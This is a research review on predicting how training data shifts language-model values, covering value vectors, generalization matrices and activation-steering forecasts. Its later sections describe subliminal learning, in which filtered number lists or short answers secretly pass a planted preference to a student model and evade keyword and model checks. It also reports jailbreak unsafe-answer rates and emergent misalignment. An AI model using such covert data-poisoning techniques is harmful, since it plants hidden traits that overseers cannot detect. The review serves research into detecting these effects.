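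Their explanation is that the change depends on how strong, coherent and well written the data is, which the method does not measure. It ranks the values by relative strength within one dataset and has no scale for comparing datasets, so it did not predict how overtly misaligned the Llama models would become. The same limit applies when different models are trained on the same data. Betley and colleagues observed misaligned answers in roughly 20% of cases with GPT-4o, about 50% with the more capable GPT-4.1, and almost none with weaker recent models. For a developer deciding whether to use a dataset, the difference between those rates matters more than whether honesty falls further than politeness.

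### Values that come with a style

An average over a dataset also can't separate qualities that always occur together. If every chosen response is both more careful and more formal than the rejected one, the data is equally consistent with a preference for care and a preference for formality. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what models infer in this situation. In its example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant that understood the patient's choices would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that picked up the coincidence would recommend more family doctors.

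In the benchmark, a model reads a series of choices by one user with a consistent preference. For example, the user might always prefer an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The next choice swaps the styles, so the model must predict whether the user will pick the harm-avoiding option in informal language or the justice-promoting option in formal language. The deep value generalization rate is the share of predictions that follow the value. The 11 values come from lists by the philosopher W. D. Ross and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Crowdworkers had rated the 20 stylistic contrasts as shallow, fairly neutral and widely applicable.

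Ashkinaze and colleagues gave 12,000 such questions to each of nine models from 2024 and early 2025. The average rate was 0.30, and every model scored below chance (0.5). More examples did not help. The rate was 0.31 after four examples and 0.30 after forty. Telling the models to generalize the underlying value raised the rate only to 0.33, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the reasoning often focused on the stylistic features. Tradition was the only value the models followed about half the time (0.51).

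The options were clear enough that people who knew which value and style each was meant to show matched them correctly 98% of the time. Models also did well when told which values were involved. The difficulty seems to be working out which value explains a series of choices.

A little algebra shows what this means for a forecast. Let c be the direction that separates the preferred value from the other one in activation space, and f the direction that separates the preferred style from the other. Every training pair then has the datapoint vector c + f. The test asks the model to choose between options that differ by c − f. If training moves the model along the dataset's average, its inclination towards the option with the preferred value is

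$$(c+f)\cdot(c-f) = \lVert c\rVert^2 - \lVert f\rVert^2$$

If c has length 1 and f has length 1.5, this comes to −1.25, and the model follows the style. A forecast that only lists values would miss this, because when c and f are perpendicular, the dataset's projection on c is positive no matter how long f is, so the value would appear near the top of the ranking. Adding directions for formality, response length and tone to the list would at least show that the style has the larger projection. This example assumes that length in activation space decides what a model learns, which has not been tested.

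The benchmark is indirect evidence about training, because its models learned from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Ashkinaze and colleagues present the results as a view of the inductive biases that models bring to preference data. They also chose a worst case, in which the value and the style coincide in every example. A person who knew nothing else about the user might reasonably guess that the style explained the choices too. Real preference data is messier and has more variation to learn from. Still, *Value Drifts* found that the two responses in common preference datasets take similar stances and differ mostly in style, so a forecast for values could easily pick up the difference in style instead.

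### The same data in different starting models

The strongest evidence against predicting from the data alone, which would mean predicting the same change for every model, comes from reward models. These models score responses, and developers usually make them by fine-tuning a language model on preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They gave each one prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

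The reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words of agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words of communion, such as "love" and "friends". On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing ever. The same contrast appeared in the word probabilities of the Gemma and Llama models themselves, both before and after instruction training, so the reward models probably inherited it.

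Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand steps, and stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training. Larger datasets narrowed it further, and about 100,000 pairs brought the two close together. That many pairs did not close the gap between either model and a reward model based on Qwen. Another team's pair of reward models still had a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team had used a training method designed to preserve more of the original model.

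The narrowing matters more for prediction than the gap that remained, because a forecast concerns the change in a model's values, and two models could keep different values while changing in the same way. Here, the same pairs pushed the two models in opposite directions. Between an early checkpoint and the last, the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model's scores rose for words such as "families" and fell for agency words such as "decision".

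One can picture this as training that moves each model part of the way towards a level t implied by the data:

$$\Delta v = k\,(t - v), \qquad 0 < k < 1$$

Here v is the model's starting level. If the data implies a preference of 0.2 for agency over communion, and training covers 60% of the distance from v to 0.2, then a model that starts at 1 falls by 0.48 and one that starts at −1 rises by 0.72. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.8. This is only a sketch, because DPO and reward training have no explicit target level, but it accounts for the model's starting level, which the chosen-minus-rejected formula omits.

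The problem is unavoidable with text embeddings, because the difference between the embeddings of two fixed responses is the same whichever model is about to train on them. The forecast for a preference dataset is therefore the same for every model. Activation differences vary between models because each model represents the responses differently, which may be part of why they gave better forecasts for DPO. But they still measure how the model distinguishes the two responses, not how far its own answers are from either, as the failure on HH-Harmless showed.

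These experiments used reward models with 2 or 3 billion parameters and tested them mostly on one-word answers, so an assistant trained by DPO might behave differently. The starting differences, at least, are not limited to small models. Christian and colleagues found the contrast between "freedom" and "love" in every pairing of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 assistants they compared, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and it generally grew with model size.

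### Off-policy data and the authors' verdict

Sun, Conmy and Engels call their results on prediction "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations are too simple. They still claim a real signal, because most correlations were positive and the forecasts often got the direction of the change right. Their assessment seems fair, since the method works best where values move together along one broad direction and offers no way to tell beforehand that a run such as HH-Harmless will be an exception.

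One commenter suggested that the problem may lie more in the training data than in the forecasts. Preference data is on-policy if the model being trained wrote the responses, and off-policy if they came from elsewhere. Olmo's data mixes the two. The commenter considers off-policy DPO notoriously bad, and tentatively expects DPO to work well if all the responses come from the model being trained or one close to it.

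RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, a set of slides on post-training, describes how Olmo's developers deliberately included weak models among those generating responses and used the worst response as the rejected one. The model being trained may almost never give such a response, in which case the extra probability for the chosen response in the toy model above has to come mostly from the answers the model would usually give.

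If the reader is right, on-policy data should also be easier to predict from. When both responses are samples from the starting model, its typical response lies midway between them on average, so that

$$\bar a(\text{chosen}) - \bar a(\text{natural}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[\bar a(\text{chosen}) - \bar a(\text{rejected})\big]$$

The two comparisons then point in the same direction. If a model's answers score 7 or 9 for safety, the chosen response might score 9, 2 above the rejected one and 1 above the average. A single pair can still have a chosen response that is better than the rejected one but worse than nearly everything the model writes, as in HH-Harmless, but this cannot be true on average over the dataset. A direct test would be to forecast the effects of training on on-policy and off-policy pairs with the same prompts, then train on each and compare.

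Sun, Conmy and Engels propose narrower questions for future work than the ranking of 265 values. A forecaster could predict whether one trait will increase, or which of several example responses the trained model's answer will most resemble. The second question avoids comparing values, and including a refusal among the examples would immediately show whether the forecast had predicted more than a change in refusals.

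## Predicting how training on one value changes other values

Olmo's preference data mixes many values, so a failed forecast could have many causes. Liu and colleagues simplify the problem by training models on datasets that each teach a single value.

### Training on one value at a time

The values come from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which earlier researchers had split into 211 statements of behaviour. Liu and colleagues used a language model to select the statements that describe a clear trait, show up in a single exchange, and have an opposite that an ordinary model would be willing to act out. They then removed duplicates and a few unsuitable statements by hand, which left 66 values. These include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone, and offering direct help to someone in crisis. The third condition excludes most of the constitution's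 absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons, because a model asked to act out the opposite would refuse. The results therefore apply more to an assistant's everyday character than to its firmest limits.

For DPO, the researchers needed pairs in which one response clearly follows the value better than the other. A judge model labelled 275,377 of about 335,000 pairs from six public preference datasets as relevant to at least one value. Liu and colleagues assigned each pair to at most one value, favouring the most relevant, and could fill datasets of 4,000 pairs for 49 of the 66 values. No pair appears in two datasets, so training on two values can't have similar effects merely because their datasets share examples. A pair can still teach values other than its assigned one. For instance, a response that gives fuller medical guidance may also contain fewer disclaimers.

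A base model has to learn to follow instructions before DPO, but teaching it with ordinary SFT data could change its values. To limit this, the researchers took 50,000 examples from a public SFT collection, discarded those that touched on any of the 66 values, and trained the base models on 19,748 of the rest.

For the single-value SFT runs, a language model wrote 5,000 prompts per value and answered them under an instruction to put that value above everything else, including the user's requests. The base models then trained directly on the answers. The SFT and DPO experiments differ in their data and starting models as well as in the training method, but both build on the same four base models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

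### Testing values in conflict

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models with ConflictScope, a pipeline from Liu's earlier work. A language model writes a situation in which an assistant can take either of two actions, each favoured by a different value, and then writes a user message that puts the tested model in that situation. A judge model scores how far the reply follows the value in question. In one scenario, a gardener who has read conflicting advice about pruning roses before the first frost demands a plain yes or no. The assistant can give a confident recommendation and say there is no need to ask a local expert, or, presumably, admit that the answer is uncertain.

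Liu and colleagues dropped pairs of values with very similar descriptions, because it is hard to write a scenario in which such values conflict. They generated 20 scenarios for each of the remaining 2,029 pairs and kept 11,188 of these scenarios after quality checks, so each value appears in about 340 on average.

Many user messages include a document, such as an email or an essay, that a language model was asked to write. The checks showed that the model sometimes refused, and its refusal ended up in the user's message in place of the document. The researchers found 1,240 messages with faults of this kind, repaired 952 and dropped the rest.

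### The generalization matrix

Let a be the starting model's average adherence to value v₂ over all the scenarios that involve v₂, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let a′ be its adherence after training on value v₁. The effect of training on v₁ is

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

The score for an increase in adherence to a value is the increase divided by the largest increase possible, and the score for a decrease is the decrease divided by the model's initial adherence. The generalization matrix contains the scores for every combination of 49 trained and 66 tested values.

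| Adherence before | Adherence after | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 / 0.40 | −0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 / 0.90 | −0.06 |

The original ConflictScope score also divided decreases in adherence by 1 − a, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.65 would have scored −6. The revised score can't go below −1. But when the starting adherence is high, changes of 0.05 can still give very different scores, as the last two rows show.

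On average, training closed between 26% and 42% of the gap in adherence to the target value, depending on the model and method. It also changed other values, less strongly but still considerably. For Qwen3-8B after DPO, the absolute score averaged 0.33 for the trained value and 0.18 for the others. Measurement noise accounts for some of the 0.18, because random errors raise the average of absolute scores.

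Matrices from different models and methods have an average correlation of 0.76. The correlation is 0.87 to 0.94 between different models trained by the same method, but only 0.58 to 0.69 between different methods, even when the base model is the same. So the side effects of teaching a value depend much more on the training method than on which of these models is trained.

The cause could be the method, the data or the starting point, because the experiments changed all three together. The data is a plausible cause because all four models trained on the same 4,000 preference pairs for a given value, and those pairs may have taught other things too. Agreement between methods is therefore a better guide than agreement among the four models to which side effects come from the value itself.

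### Side effects in other experiments

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) also found, in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, that teaching a model one value changes others. They used four of the six preference datasets in Liu's experiment, so their evidence is not entirely separate, but their models and tests were different. They had a language model list the values each response expressed. For each of 15 values, they kept the pairs in which exactly one response expressed it and labelled that response as chosen. They then used DPO to train eight models, some base and some already post-trained, from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families.

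The researchers had the trained models answer 6,360 prompts about 212 political topics. Models trained for creativity also often expressed innovation, and those trained for justice often expressed fairness, which is unsurprising because the values in each pair are similar. The effects on safety were less obvious. When given harmful requests, models trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused more often than before, and models trained for deception or violence refused less often. Training for creativity reduced refusals more than training for either deception or violence. Training for any of the 15 values made the models express more empathy and validate users more. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed these changes in values and behavior.

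But Arora and colleagues measured these side effects while a system prompt also told the model to express the target value. In the post-trained Mistral model, training alone raised the average frequency of the target value from 2.8% to 4.5% of responses, the prompt alone raised it to 42.9%, and the two together raised it to 48.8%. The results for post-trained models therefore mostly show the effect of prompting for a value. The base models give better evidence about training. In Mistral's base model, training alone raised the frequency from 1.6% to 10.5%, the prompt alone had almost no effect, and the two together raised it to 26.2%.

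The datasets also differed in size. Creativity had 30,779 pairs and violence only 637, which may help explain why creativity weakened refusals more. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every value the same number of examples. Some labels were also less reliable than others. Human annotators confirmed the target value in about 77% of the examples they checked, averaged over the 15 values, but in only 38% of those for empathy.

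A generalization matrix can also miss side effects that cancel out. If training makes a model kinder in half of the scenarios and less kind by the same amount in the other half, its average adherence to kindness will not change, although its behaviour will. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) looks for such effects by recording how far each of ten broad human values shifts in each scenario and then correlating the shifts. A strong correlation means that two values tend to move together, or in opposite directions, across scenarios.

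In Chen and Shen's experiments with prompts, the overall strength of this coupling stayed between 0.09 and 0.15, while the change in the target value ranged from −0.18 to 0.83. They conclude that interventions with similar gains can have substantially different side effects. The narrow range of coupling suggests that these differences were modest, but the results do show that a large gain in the target value can come with no more coupling than a small one.

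### Five ways to represent a value

To forecast the matrix, Liu and colleagues turn each value into a vector and take the cosine similarity between the vectors for the trained and tested values. If the vectors are similar, training on one value should strengthen the other. They score each method by the Spearman correlation between these similarities and the matrix entries, excluding those where the trained and tested values are the same.

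They compare five kinds of vector. All except the first use responses that the base model wrote to support or oppose the value.

| Representation | How the researchers compute it | Uses the model's internals | Requires training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description embedding | Embed the value's written definition | No | No |
| Behaviour embedding | Embed the responses and subtract opposing from supporting | No | No |
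| Weight difference | Fine-tune one copy on each kind of response and subtract the weights | Yes | Two runs per value |
| Persona vector | Subtract mean activations on opposing responses from those on supporting ones | Yes | No |
| Gradient | Average the DPO loss gradient over pairs of responses | Yes | No |

The best methods that use activations reached a correlation of 0.45, averaged over the four models and two training methods. Description embeddings reached 0.05, barely better than guessing. Behaviour embeddings from the same embedding model did much better than description embeddings, but significantly worse than the best activation methods. Part of the improvement therefore comes from using examples of behaviour, and part from using the model's activations.

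The two best methods were persona vectors and gradients. Weight differences did worse, although they are the only representation that records what training does to the model. Gradients were never the best method when Sun, Conmy and Engels forecast the effects of whole datasets. They may do better here because both vectors come from the same computation on examples written to show one value clearly.

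The descriptions of the values may have failed because values that conflict can be worded similarly. One value is to raise concerns and ask necessary clarifying questions before a task, and another is to get on with clear requests without asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The two definitions share much of their vocabulary, so an embedding model may well place them close together. But a model trained to ask more questions would probably do worse on the second value, a conflict that is visible in responses but not in the definitions.

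Liu and colleagues also tried to improve the forecast by computing the vectors from the actual DPO training pairs instead of generic examples. Persona vectors improved only slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and gradients became significantly worse. A large improvement would have been expected, because the actual pairs capture whatever they taught besides the intended value. Liu and colleagues suggest that the generic examples show a sharper contrast between supporting and opposing a value.

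That result is convenient for a developer who knows which value a dataset will teach, because they can make a forecast without the dataset. It is less encouraging for anyone with a dataset whose effects are unknown, because neither method used the extra information in the real pairs about what the models would learn. The result is also some evidence against the idea that incidental content in the pairs caused most of the side effects, although an average over activations may be too crude to pick up such content.

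Other choices mattered less. Persona vectors from different layers, except the final layer of the Qwen models, gave nearly the same similarities between values (average correlation above 0.9). For the smaller models' SFT runs, examples written by the base model gave better forecasts on average than examples written by a version trained to follow instructions.

### What a correlation of 0.45 is worth

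If the predicted and actual effects roughly follow bell curves, a Spearman correlation of 0.45 means that the forecast orders about 65% of pairs of effects correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Suppose a developer plans to train a model to avoid a preachy tone and wants to know which of the other 65 values will decline most. Under the same assumption, about 30% of the effects that the forecast places in the worst tenth will belong there, so the developer's list of six or seven values would contain about two of the right ones. That is three times as many as choosing at random would find, but the list would still miss most of the worst-affected values.

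Such a forecast can help a developer decide which values to test first after training, but it can't replace the tests or show that a dataset is safe to use. Like a projection, a cosine similarity only helps to rank the effects. It doesn't predict how much a value will rise, or whether it will rise at all. Most of the gap between the forecast's score of 0.45 and a perfect score must have causes other than its symmetry, since a symmetric forecast could score at most 0.89.

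Noise is one possible cause of the persona vectors' shortfall, and an earlier pilot gives some idea of how much noise there is. *may research note*, published on Liu's website, used DPO to train a model on nine prohibitions, such as those against white lies and stereotypes, one at a time. Repeating the experiment with different divisions of the data into training and test sets gave matrices of effects that correlated at about 0.8. A matrix from another model trained on the same prohibitions correlated with the results at about 0.63, while predictions from persona vectors correlated at 0.32. Each correlation rests on only 72 effects, but together they suggest that noise alone does not explain the vectors' shortfall.

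In the larger study, copying another model's results is an even stronger baseline. Matrices from different models trained by the same method correlate at about 0.9, twice the correlation the best vectors achieve. A developer who planned to teach one of these 49 values with similar data could therefore predict the effects on other values much better by looking up another model's results than by using vectors. Vectors are more useful for values that nobody has yet trained in isolation, because computing them takes only some example responses.

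Differences in caution, which may have inflated the forecasts for whole datasets, could also produce part of the 0.45. Some of the 66 values call for more caution, such as holding back in unfamiliar situations, and others for less, such as leaving out warnings about unlikely harms. Let c_i be positive for a cautious value and negative for a permissive one. If caution dominated both the vectors and the effects of training, then

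$$\cos(w_i,w_j)\approx c_i c_j,\qquad G(i,j)\approx k\,c_i c_j$$

for some positive constant k. The forecast would correctly predict that cautious values strengthen one another and weaken permissive ones, while capturing nothing else about them. Liu and colleagues reduced the influence of refusals by leaving out values whose opposite a model would refuse to act out, but that doesn't remove a broader difference in caution. Removing the main shared direction from the vectors and the matrix, and then correlating what is left, would show how much of the score depends on it.

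### How far models agree about values

The relationships between values, as measured with persona vectors, are similar across models. Liu and colleagues computed the similarities between all 66 values in each of the four base models, before and after the neutral SFT. The eight sets of similarities correlated with one another at 0.84 on average. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that different models share a value space.

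The vectors from different base models match one another much better than they match the results of training, so the models may share the same errors. The researchers also used the same prompts and filtering model to collect examples from every base model, which probably made the vectors more alike. Still, if the agreement holds more widely, a developer could get a rough forecast for a closed model by computing the vectors in an open one.

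### Training on several values at once

Developers rarely want to teach only one value. Liu and colleagues call a list of desired values an alignment target, and measure its coherence by the average similarity between the vectors of its n values:

$$\text{coherence}(T)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(w_i,w_j)$$

A target with six values has 15 pairs to average. The researchers expected that a model trained on a coherent target would hold to it more firmly under pressure. They chose 64 targets of six values each, covering a wide range of coherence, and used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each.

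The robustness test first measured how often each model followed its target in ordinary scenarios. It then put the model in a conversation where an earlier reply, attributed to the model, had gone against the target. A robust model returns to its trained values, while a fragile one continues in the same way as the earlier reply. After correcting for ordinary adherence, the correlation between coherence and robustness was 0.43, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 given the 64 models tested. Two alternative measures of robustness gave correlations of 0.58 and 0.62.

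Coherence computed from description embeddings had a correlation of only 0.12 with robustness, which could easily be chance. This comparison somewhat favours persona vectors, because the researchers chose the targets to vary widely in coherence as measured by persona vectors. The targets may have varied less in coherence as measured by description embeddings, which would have made any real relationship with robustness harder to detect.

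The cause of the relationship is also uncertain. Six similar values amount to 12,000 training pairs that teach much the same behavior, so the models with coherent targets may have had more training on fewer behaviors. Coherent targets may also contain more values of a certain kind, such as values about emotional support, which may be easier to maintain under pressure. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could adjust the amount of data until models with coherent and incoherent targets had learned their values equally well, and then compare their robustness.

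A developer drafting a constitution can calculate the measure before training, using little compute. But a list of near-synonyms would score highest on coherence, and a useful assistant needs values that sometimes conflict, such as candour and kindness. Low coherence is therefore a better reason to test a combination carefully than to drop a value.

### Grouping values by their vectors

Liu and colleagues also use persona vectors to sort values into categories, a procedure they call ValueMap. They applied it to 266 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations, using vectors from a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. A clustering algorithm divided the values into four groups: attunement (supporting users' relationships and emotional growth), rigor (careful reasoning and good work), stewardship (the welfare of society and third parties), and integrity (honesty and professional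 norms).

If the categories are useful for forecasting, training on one value should have similar side effects to training on another in the same category. The researchers tested this on the 49 trained values by comparing rows of the generalization matrix. Their score measures how many standard deviations a grouping lies above random groupings with categories of the same sizes. ValueMap scored 2.61 over all the experiments, compared with 1.62 for a taxonomy derived from theories of human values and 0.95 for the one Huang and colleagues built from descriptions.

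The boundaries between the categories are less stable than these scores suggest. When the researchers repeated the procedure with vectors from Qwen3-8B, the two groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. Yet the similarities between values correlated at 0.82 across the two models. Many values probably lie between groups, so a small difference in the vectors is enough to move them to another category. To predict what else will change when a model trains on a particular value, a developer should therefore look at that value's nearest neighbours rather than its category.

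## Simulating training by adding the data's average activation

The forecasts described so far compare a dataset with a list of value vectors. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the dataset's average activation to the untrained model while it answers test questions, and treats the answers as a preview of what the trained model would write. The paper calls this method Manipulating Data Features (MDF) and reports that it reliably predicts unintended behaviour with about 20% of the compute needed for fine-tuning.

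### How the simulation works

The forecaster runs the starting model on each of the n training examples and records the activation at the last token of the example. The average at layer ℓ is

$$\bar h_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{i,\ell}$$

where h_{i,ℓ} is the last-token activation for example i. Wang and colleagues use the last token as a summary of the example, since its activation can draw on all the text before it.

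The forecaster then gives the same model a test question. At every layer, the activation a_ℓ becomes

$$\tilde a_\ell = a_\ell + \alpha\,\bar h_\ell$$

The coefficient α controls the strength of the simulated training. The model's weights stay the same.

Finally, the forecaster scores the answers. If Φ is 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't, the predicted rate is the average over the test questions:

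$$P(\alpha) = \operatorname{mean}_{x}\;\Phi\big(M(x;\tilde a)\big)$$

With α = 0 this is the starting model's own rate, so P(α) − P(0) is the predicted change.

For a small coefficient, the method is closely related to projection. Let f(a) be the probability that the model shows the behaviour when its activation at some layer is a. Then

$$f(a+\alpha \bar h) \approx f(a) + \alpha\,\bar h\cdot\nabla f(a)$$

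The last term is α times the dot product of the dataset's vector with the direction that most increases the behaviour on that question. This direction comes from the model and is in effect a separate value vector for each question, so nobody has to build one from example responses. The method also predicts the rate of the behaviour, not just a ranking.

The drawback of MDF is that the forecaster has to know what to ask, as *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out. Someone with no reason to suspect that a dataset promotes pandas is unlikely to ask the model about its favourite animal. MDF also needs a set of questions and a way of scoring the answers for each behaviour, whereas projection can rank hundreds of values from one pass through the data.

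### Data with a hidden preference

Most of the tests use data from experiments on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. The experimenters give a "teacher" model a system prompt telling it that it loves pandas, have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any output that contains anything besides numbers or that hints at pandas. They then fine-tune a "student", normally another copy of the same starting model, on the remaining data. The student never sees the system prompt, but it names pandas as its favourite animal more often than before. The partisan models similarly passed on their opinions through answers to mathematics questions.

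Wang and colleagues used number sequences for the panda preference. For Ronald Reagan, the UK and New York City they used short answers to ordinary instructions, such as a request for a rhyme scheme. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything in the filtered data, although GPT-4o's prompt explained subliminal learning and listed possible signs of a preference for Reagan. The researchers also made "normal" datasets of the same kinds for comparison.

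They measured how often the model's output mentioned the favoured animal, person or place when they asked for its favourite. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Preference | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

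The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good. The Reagan forecast has the right direction, but it shows a rise of only 12.6 points, and the actual rise was 89. A developer who saw it would expect a mild preference, but the trained model mentions Reagan almost every time. The method's forecast was also much too low for pandas on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where it predicted a rate of 23.2% and training produced 63.4%.

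The forecast for New York has the wrong direction, but the predicted changes rank the four preferences correctly, from Reagan down to New York, so their Spearman correlation with the actual changes is 1. This is weak evidence that the method predicts well, because there are only four cases and the predicted changes differ by as little as 0.2 points.

Wang and colleagues treat New York as an anomaly to explore in future work. Training on the normal data also reduced the preference for New York, from 75.8% to 0.8%. Training on this kind of short answer apparently stopped the model from naming New York whether or not the data favoured the city. The rate was slightly higher after training on the biased data than after training on the normal data, so MDF may have detected the bias but missed a much larger effect that both datasets shared.

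The paper's results table makes this second failure easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues enter a prediction as 0 if it differs from the starting rate by less than a threshold, which varies with the model and the task. For the normal New York data, the method predicted no notable change, but the rate fell by 75 points to 0.8%. The table shows a prediction of 0 beside that 0.8%, which looks like a near-perfect forecast.

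The starting model's activations seem to reflect the hidden preference. Wang and colleagues converted activations directly into word probabilities for 200 examples from each dataset and compared the probability of "New York City". It hardly differed between the datasets near the start of the text, but later in the text it was higher for the biased data. This supports taking activations from the last token. But even when a preference is visible in the activations, training can push the model's answers the other way.

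### Safety and cost

For the safety tests, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on four datasets without explicitly harmful text and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to 200 prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Two datasets had 100 ordinary instructions each, one with discussion of safety topics and one without. The other two had 6,000 programming tasks each, one with secure code and one with insecure code. Before fine-tuning, 40.75% of the model's answers were unsafe.

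| Training data | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with safety topics | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Instructions without safety topics | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Insecure code | 45.40% | 44.85% |

MDF correctly predicted that all four rates would rise, though the first rise is small enough to be chance. The forecasts put the datasets in the right order within each pair but not across pairs, because they rated the instructions as more dangerous than the code. On average, the predictions missed the actual rates by 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 points for a prediction of no change.

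The evidence that MDF saves time is clearer than the evidence that it predicts accurately. On Qwen3-14B with the panda data, MDF took 449 seconds on one GPU and fine-tuning took 2,519. On Gemma-3-12b, MDF took 708 seconds and fine-tuning took 7,371. These training runs were short, so MDF saved only about 35 minutes on Qwen3-14B, and a developer could simply have trained the model and checked the result. The method would be more valuable for expensive runs, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on those. Trying each additional coefficient also takes more time, because the model has to answer all the test questions again.

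### Choosing the coefficient without the answer

Wang and colleagues tried coefficients from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the prediction. In their appendix, they describe the rule as choosing the largest coefficient at which the model shows as much of the behaviour as possible while still writing coherently. A forecaster could apply that rule before training, but it assumes that the behaviour will increase. Because the range includes 0, the highest rate found can't be below the starting rate, so the rule can never predict a decrease and could not have given the right answer for New York.

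If a forecaster had instead fixed the coefficient at 1 in advance, the predicted rate with 32 examples of the Reagan data would have been 18.8%, close to the published 22.0%. For the instruction datasets, the predictions would have been 43.25% with safety topics and 46.90% without, both closer to the actual rates than the published predictions were. So the published results do not depend entirely on a lucky choice of coefficient. But with a coefficient of 3, the Reagan forecast drops to 3.2%, and the predicted rates of unsafe answers drop to about 1% or less. At that strength the model tends to produce repetitive nonsense, which isn't counted as praise for Reagan or as dangerous advice.

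One likely reason for the collapse is that MDF adds the whole average activation, including everything the dataset shares with other text. This shared part cancels out when ranking by projection, but it disturbs the model when added to its activations. The disturbance also accumulates, because the residual stream carries each layer's addition forward to the next.

Negative coefficients help separate this disturbance from the effect of the data's direction. If the direction causes the change, subtracting the vector should have the opposite effect to adding it. Half the difference between the two results estimates the directional part:

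$$\text{directional part} = \frac{P(\alpha)-P(-\alpha)}{2}$$

Any effect that is the same for both signs drops out. The coefficients that Wang and colleagues tried include −2 and 2:

| Data | P(−2) | P(0) | P(2) | Directional part | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with safety topics | 48.00% | 40.75% | 47.25% | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| Instructions without safety topics | 40.35% | 40.75% | 52.10% | +5.9 | +4.1 |
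| Reagan, 32 examples | 3.6% | 9.4% | 21.4% | +8.9 | +89.0 |

For the instructions with safety topics, adding and subtracting the vector raised the rate of unsafe answers by about the same amount. The predicted rise of 6.5 points is therefore almost no evidence of which way this data pushes the model. Adding a random vector lowered the rate to 35.7%, so not every disturbance raises it. For the other two datasets, the direction clearly mattered. On both instruction datasets, the directional part is much closer to the actual change than the published prediction, but two cases chosen after the fact can't show that using it is a better method.

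The number of examples made little difference. At a coefficient of 1, the Reagan forecast was 15.6% with four examples and 16.6% with 256. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was partly because every example in the dataset came from the biased source. They left testing mixtures of biased and normal data and scoring single examples for future work.

Mixtures would probably be much harder. If a fraction q of the examples is biased, the average activation is

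$$\bar h = q\,\bar h_{\text{biased}} + (1-q)\,\bar h_{\text{normal}}$$

With 10% biased data and a coefficient of 2, the biased part has an effective coefficient of 0.2. A coefficient of 1 raised the Reagan rate by about 9 points, so if the effect is linear, the predicted rise would be less than 2 points, and the threshold might well reduce that to nothing. The forecaster couldn't compensate with a larger coefficient, because the model's output would become incoherent before the coefficient was large enough.

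### When a dataset acts like one added vector

MDF assumes that training on a dataset has roughly the same effect as adding a vector. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give the best evidence that this can happen. They compare two vectors. The teacher vector is the average shift in activation that the system prompt causes in the starting model M, and the student vector is the average shift that fine-tuning causes:

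$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_M(s_{\text{trait}},x) - h_M(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{M'}(s_{\text{neutral}},x) - h_M(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

Here s is the system prompt, x is a request for numbers, and M′ is the trained student. During training, the student's shift became increasingly aligned with the teacher vector. The cosine similarity stayed near 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt.

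The researchers also tested whether the vectors cause the transfer. When they removed the teacher vector from the prompted teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When they dropped the prompt and added the vector instead, the numbers transmitted the trait. Undoing the change along the student vector in a trained student removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour, so a single direction explains much of the effect but not all of it.

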